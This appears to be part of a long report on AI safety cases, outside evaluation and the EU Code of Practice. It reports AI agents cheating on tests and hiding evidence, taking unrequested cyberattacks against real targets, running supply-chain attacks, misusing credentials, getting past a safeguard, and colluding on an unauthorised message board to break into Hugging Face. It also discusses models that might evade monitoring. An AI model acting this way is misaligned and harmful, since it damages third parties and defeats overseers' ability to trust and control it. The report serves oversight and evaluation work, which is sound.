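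The January breach undermines the earlier reports the most. In February, Anthropic twice rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, without knowing that an early version of the model had broken into a real system the month before, even though the evidence was in the company's own transcripts. The final search is reassuring about the number of incidents, but it relied on Claude to review Claude's own actions, so its results depend on Claim 1.

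### A gap in the weapons safeguards

The August report also revealed a failure that the February one had missed. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, with classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted until April 2026 and covered about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations. A setting intended only for staff had switched off the blocking and the record-keeping, so none of the traffic reached a monitoring system.

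Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations afterwards. It flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. People read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. In a separate lapse in April, some contractors obtained a key to models that included Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

The February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The Nimrod's safety case had a similar omission. Anthropic sensibly concluded, and told its readers, that other unknown problems were now more likely. That conclusion also applies to the August report, but Claim 7 does not allow for it.

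### How Anthropic revised its rating

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, so the change reflected lower confidence in its own knowledge more than a finding that the models had become worse. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again attributed its assessment to increased uncertainty after the disclosures.

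A safety case should change in this way in response to bad news, and the Nimrod case never did. The consequences of the new rating are harder to find. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, and no rule in the policy depends on whether the risk is "low" or "very low". The terms are also open to argument, because nobody outside the company can say how many more breaches would make the risk moderate.

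In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these documents. He noted that Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it did not have to, and said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to reveal them. The report left him somewhat more optimistic, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

### What METR could see, and what changed

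METR has reviewed every stage of the series, with access that varied a good deal.

| Subject of the review | Anthropic's publication | METR's review | What METR had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | 28 October 2025 | Same day | Drafts with and without redactions, and other materials |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 10 February 2026 | 12 March | The five redacted passages, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
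| Automated research, February report | 24 February | 8 May | The evidence from the March review and further material |
| Misalignment, August report | 14 August | 20 October | The internal version of the report only |
| Automated research, August report | 14 August | 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

After the pilot, each review appeared at least four weeks after the report it concerned, and both reviews of the August report took more than nine weeks. These reviews came too late to affect a release, but they could still lead to changes in the text, and in the spring of 2026 they coincided with changes. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report as it stood on 11 February and a later version it received on 3 March, and expected the public document to move closer to the later one. METR's May review of the section on automated research also covered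 an original and an update, with an appendix on the differences. METR promised a further review if the final public wording affected its opinions.

In its May review, METR objected to the use of a staff survey as evidence of how far models had automated research, and pointed to a gap in the argument. The objection to the survey shows what an outside reviewer can add. Employees may believe they are accurately judging a tool's effect on their work, but their impressions are weak evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so readers would know what they had to take on trust.

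The review of the August misalignment argument was the thinnest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight. They saw no evidence beyond the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz summarized METR's position that autumn as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer who sees only the written case can test its logic, but cannot discover incidents that the company left out or has not yet found.

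METR's review of the section on automated research, two weeks later, had much better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. With that access, METR was able to contradict Anthropic on whether the company's models might already have crossed the research threshold in July, which mattered under Anthropic's policy.

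## Testing by METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders

Most outside scrutiny since 2023 has consisted of testing the models directly, though METR has also reviewed the written arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. A developer can cite test results as evidence in a safety case, but their value depends on what the testers could see, how long they had and what they could publish.

### Early tests and voluntary agreements

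Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested early versions of it for the ability to copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that reliably judging the released model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. After ARC Evals became METR, it described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. It wanted to correct the impression that it oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public of anything alarming. METR also thought developers' reluctance to share access limited outside testing more than its own capacity did.

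Governments then began testing too. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon founded its own. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) makes clear that such agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the terms could decline (CAISI is the US institute's current name).

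### What the terms of access decide

Testers need time to learn how to elicit a model's full abilities. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. A tester of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. In a survey that summer, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous period that any outside evaluator had before a release. One company answered more than three weeks and another more than two weeks. Other evaluators may have had less time.

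Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, because testing only the released version may measure its refusals rather than its capabilities. Seeing the model's raw step-by-step reasoning can help them spot sandbagging.

Outside testers' contracts can limit what the public learns from their evaluations. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve what it published. METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

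In an earlier case, METR's report on GPT-5, the redactions were small. Lucas Sato of METR said the group had cut details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the cuts affected neither the conclusions nor the tone. Readers cannot check this, though METR would have had little reason to mention the cuts if it wanted to hide them.

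Funding is another problem. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that the field lacks a viable business model. METR is better off than most, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. Developers can reasonably worry that secrets will leak through a tester, but they can also use that worry as an excuse to withhold embarrassing evidence.

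### Three answers about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR good access to GPT-5.6 Sol by the standards of such tests, providing the final version, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

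The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
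|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The first figure is about a day and a half of work and the last is nearly seven working weeks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

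METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the model's own developer. In a safety case, METR's work could support the modest claim that informed outsiders saw no sign of a leap in capabilities, but not an inability argument that relied on the model falling below a particular time horizon.

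METR also learned that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to tell another copy to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI could catch such crude misconduct, because it would then probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This inference has the same weakness as Anthropic's first claim in its August report, because it assumes that dangerous tendencies would be visible. METR acknowledged this, saying that if later models misbehaved less, it would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Ordinary tests before release could not settle the question, which would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

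About two weeks after METR published this, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a good sign, but it judged that monitoring by the incidents OpenAI had caught and shared with it.

### Unrequested attacks in the UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute has mostly tested what models can do. Its 95 short cyber tasks cover skills such as finding weaknesses in software and breaking encryption. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. High scores are useful to a safety case mainly as counter-evidence, because the developer can no longer claim that its model lacks the skill.

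In the summer of 2026 the institute found by accident that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs of one cyber challenge, which the institute had tested with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to plant harmful code in open-source software maintained by volunteers.

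The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would work as a real attacker does, and it had switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse. OpenAI stressed that these conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. It also reported that its models had reached the public internet in tests by Irregular, a security company that had meant to isolate them. OpenAI's point is fair for customers, but it is less reassuring about the company's own laboratories, where staff also run models without the usual safeguards, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. The incidents also show that outside testers can cause harm, so a safety case for a dangerous model should cover the tests too.

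The institute tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the model, again without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people install and trust. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of its task.

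The figure is strong evidence that Astra, without added protections, does not reliably keep to its assignment. It does not show how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because the testers chose a scenario in which an attack was possible and removed a safeguard. It also does not measure how well the classifiers work, so a developer relying on them would have to show separately that they stop such attacks.

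Another simulation seems to point the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that reviewers flagged 34 serious cases for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case Astra took a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to get past a safeguard. Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often. Both results can be true, since a model may behave better in everyday work and worse when a cyberattack would help it finish a hard task. A safety case that cited only the 34 flags would leave out the evidence that matters most for a model with Critical cyber abilities.

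Irregular also measured Astra's skill on tasks that use real, current software with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither it nor the comparison model solved any in the "elite" tier. This suggests a ceiling on Astra's ability, at least on these tasks and with the methods Irregular used to elicit it.

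### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the July attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

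The agents' motive matters to anyone designing safeguards, because a developer that locked away only the answers would have left the agents with much the same reason to break in. The message board finding disproves the assumption, which a containment argument might easily make, that agents running in separate environments will fail or misbehave independently.

No test of a finished model would have revealed any of this. On 28 July, METR had published an outline of how outsiders might investigate such incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. By early October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's breaches.

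An investigation of this kind starts after the damage, and outsiders can examine only the incidents they know about. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the allegation, on which no court has yet ruled. Investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders.

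### Evaluators inside the companies

The attack strengthened the argument for letting outsiders in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) explains why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. A misaligned model might do its worst damage inside the company long before then, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

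Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, are supposed to close these gaps. Amodei and Altman both promised them in September. The companies had made these arrangements by the end of November:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Publication | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with six staff who have employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Access began by 15 October |
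| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Review under way in October |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, safeguards and alignment | More limited than METR's rights | Early stage in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Four-month pilot announced on 16 November |
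| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | Public reporting planned | Agreement announced on 16 November |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Six weeks, due to start in early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Agreement announced on 16 November |

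Anthropic has come closest to keeping its promise. METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms followed hard bargaining, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

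Accenture's independence is less convincing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it. Yet Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but a consultancy that wants more business from a developer has a reason to soften its criticism.

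OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* included procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with staff. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

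In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." If someone who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

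According to thezvi, Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is weaker than a right to publish, but an evaluator is much more useful to readers when it can describe its own blind spots.

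The terms allow Transluce to read OpenAI's "safety case documentation", and Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee even where the public version is redacted. Transluce did not promise to assess the safety cases, and its six weeks are mainly for the alignment tests. Even so, outsiders could compare some of OpenAI's private claims with the evidence.

By December 2026 the OpenAI pilots had barely begun, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. The embedded evaluators' effect will also depend on what the companies do with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators should publicly verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. It warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if the findings had little influence on development decisions. The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly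 cover access and publication, and let the developer decide how to respond to a bad finding.

### The White House accord and a planned standards body

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. Under it, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company can therefore choose an evaluator, who could satisfy the wording by testing a few models, instead of an auditor, who would normally check whether the company's controls work as it says they do.

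Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the accord when they announced their evaluators, so two of the six signatories had taken some action by December. It is unclear whether the other four had appointed anyone under it. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. A company could use the accord to justify doing less than it had promised.

Outside evaluators still have no agreed rules on how much access they need or how to report what they find. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to address some of this through a new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they aim to set up by early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the plan.

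The body could usefully begin with questions that already cause test results to differ, such as how to score a model that cheats. Another candidate is the recommendation in an Anthropic paper of 13 November to test models over whole conversations and fail any model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Kumari described that proposal in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* and observed that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. If the same companies also write the standards, they will set the criteria for their own tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, meanwhile, publishes a standard for the minimum conditions under which outsiders should work, and Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

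## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Companies wrote most of the rules described so far for themselves. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have also had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet those duties. A company that follows it must explain in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable and give that explanation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The explanation comes close to a safety case, but no official has to accept it before the model goes on sale.

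### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises its duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

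A systemic risk is a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, that comes specifically from abilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power. The experts who drafted the Code's safety rules assumed that they would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

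The law gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk or when a risk is low enough. The Commission appointed independent experts to supply this detail, and published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the only one limited to models with systemic risk.

### What signing means, and who signed

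Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the advantage of signing is that regulators assume a provider following the Code meets the corresponding requirements. However, the Code's own statement of objectives says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

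The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. In the summer of 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

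### What changed in the drafting

The drafters published several drafts over nine months. According to LexisNexis, the third, dated 11 March 2025, removed the key performance indicators and gave providers more freedom in how they met the Code's safety aims. Under that draft, each provider would also define its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. The final text keeps that approach, so the regulator does not set the limit on risk.

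The final chapter's ten commitments and glossary do not use the term "safety case". The chapter does call for most of what a safety case contains, under other names.

### The procedure step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lays out a cycle that a developer must complete at least once before it puts a model on the market.

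| Step | What the developer does | Counterpart in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how it assesses risks across its models, what risk tiers it uses and when it expects to reach the next one | None, since this is a company policy and not an argument about one system |
| Identification | Searches for systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm | The hazard search that comes before the argument |
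| Analysis | Gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm | Evidence |
| Acceptance | Compares each risk, and the overall risk, with its own criteria, allowing a safety margin | The claim |
| Mitigation | Adds safeguards if the risk is too high, then repeats the earlier steps | Evidence for a safeguards argument |
| Model Report | Justifies the decision to proceed and documents everything behind it | The argument and its context |

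Developers must assess four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the deceptive steering of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, using past incidents, the model's characteristics and a long list of possible sources of risk. The Code requires both the systematic search and the estimates of likelihood that simeon_c found missing in 2023.

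The Code lets developers express a risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". A word leaves outsiders with the same difficulty they had with Anthropic's "unlikely". The criteria for accepting risk rest on tiers that the developer defines by a model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. Like the companies' capability thresholds, these tiers describe what a model can do and do not by themselves limit how much harm is likely.

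The Code partly fixes this by making the developer explain why its tiers ensure the risk is acceptable, which is the explanation Buhl and colleagues had wanted. The safety margin must also allow for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's abilities, that the model will improve after testing, or that someone will get around the safeguards.

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and redo the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so as written it is broader than Google's safety case requirement, which applies only to deployment. But the developer does not have to complete the full assessment until it is about to put the model on the market. Until then it can run lighter tests at points it chooses, so it may learn too late that a model in its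 laboratory was dangerous. After release it has to repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its justification, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the document that most resembles a safety case. It contains the developer's "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions matter because every inability argument eventually stops holding. A developer relying on such an argument might write that it fails once users can connect the model to a certain tool, and would then have to update the report when somebody builds that tool.

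The developer supports this justification with evidence, including all test results relevant to the risks, how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, the assumptions about how people will use it, and the known limits of each safeguard. The developer also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. If a model misbehaved in 5% of its attempts, five random samples would miss the behaviour about 77% of the time (0.95^5), and it would take 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more samples, and obliges the developer to include any transcript that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

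For some purposes, this evidence is better than what companies publish. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions, whereas the public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report could not see its most informative incident, but the AI Office should see the equivalent material in a Model Report.

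The Code's weak point is that the AI Office need not receive the report until the day the model goes on the market, which leaves it no time to find a flaw before customers start using the model. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends the justification without delay. A nuclear regulator can reject a safety case before the reactor starts, whereas under the Code the developer sets the criteria, judges the model against them and releases it, and the regulator can object afterwards.

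The Code also does not require anyone to challenge the developer's safety argument. The developer must assign someone to assure its board that its risk management is adequate, but it needs outside assurance only "as appropriate". OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter on this point because they call for a dissenting report, but they are only recommendations.

### When outside evaluators are compulsory

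Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for each systemic risk, with two exemptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that counts as safe. The other applies if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not appoint one, and the developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that uses either exemption must justify this in the Model Report.

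To count as similarly safe, the new model must introduce no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the earlier model on up-to-date benchmarks, and have no known differences that would make it riskier. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

For example, suppose a developer has taken Model A through the full procedure and sent its report to the AI Office. It then trains Model B, a smaller and cheaper version with the same safeguards, which scores slightly lower than A on every relevant test. B needs no outside evaluators. Next the developer trains Model C, which can break into a simulated company network that A could not break into. C is not similarly safe for cyberattacks, so outsiders have to test it for that risk. If C is no better than A at manipulating people, the exemption may still cover manipulation, because the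 comparison is separate for each risk. An improvement like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview on the UK institute's practice network would rule out the exemption.

This arrangement saves evaluators from testing every minor release, but it has two gaps. A model released before the Code can serve as the safe reference without having gone through the procedure, unless there are other reasons to doubt its safety. And a model that passes as a small improvement can become the reference for the next one after its own full assessment, so several small improvements could add up to a large one without an outside test. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who wrote the 2023 critique as simeon_c, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, but he expected the Code to significantly affect companies' practices by mid-2026.

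After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's reasoning where it exists, again unless the model is similarly safe. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators must also be financially independent of the developer, which might be hard to show for a consultancy that runs a joint business with it, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

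The Code requires external testing of the model but leaves external review of the developer's justification to the AI Office. The developer must attach any available reports from its outside evaluators to the Model Report and explain whether their findings influenced its decision, but the evaluators do not have to judge the justification.

### How OpenAI answered the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes the framework that the Code calls for and also serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, so two documents now describe how the company handles severe risks.

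| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; all four weapon types; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
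| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each danger except manipulation |
| Written reasoning | Safeguards Reports | A justification for accepting the risk, with the conditions under which it may fail |
| Outsiders | Tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Experts whom OpenAI "may" consult |

The law required OpenAI to address manipulation again, a year after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, and to take much smaller disasters into account. It also introduced a requirement to state when a justification would stop holding, which a careful reader of a Safeguards Report would have wanted.

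OpenAI's document falls short of the Code in other places. Under the Code, as set out by Samwald and colleagues, a developer may replace measurable tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four compulsory ones. Manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI's document has no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than tests beforehand. That may be true, and it would be a reason to change the Code, but the Code as written still requires tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in the full version, which is not public.

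The highest tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level in almost the same words, and OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September. The Code requires the scale to include a tier that the model has not reached. If that puts Astra in Tier 3, OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier and explain why a model in the third was safe enough to release.

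The Code could also help settle whether OpenAI should have anticipated Astra's abilities. A developer's framework must estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. The public summary contains no such estimate, but if OpenAI followed the Code, the AI Office has one.

OpenAI's document is vaguer than the Code about outside evaluators and internal use. The Code requires outside evaluators unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" their input. OpenAI applies its procedures to released models, but to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a case, though it came from a test rather than a product.

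### The Commission's powers and first questions

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model and evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code.

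Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. That is large enough to affect a decision about a release, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation probably is not.

The European Commission intends to use technical discussions with developers before it turns to fines. It calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and has held them since 2025. This approach suits a field where good practice is not yet settled, but the AI Office also needs enough specialists to challenge a developer's reasoning. The Code's drafters thought the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people, and suggested paying far more than usual government salaries to recruit them.

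Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right because Borak (2026) had already described the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal discussions.

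The Commission then turned to the summer's breaches, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German account of that report, the Commission thought the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered was insufficient and asked for more.

The requests exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers the breaches, which happened during tests. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers think it does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

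Even on the official's reading, the law starts to apply only after containment has failed. The Code's signatories agreed to more than that, including assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, from development onwards. A developer must also update its Model Report when a serious incident involving the model, or a similar one, undermines the case for releasing it. Several of the models in the breaches were close relatives of released ones. The AI Office could therefore ask whether the companies revised the released models' reports, and it would not first have to establish that the Act covers the tests.

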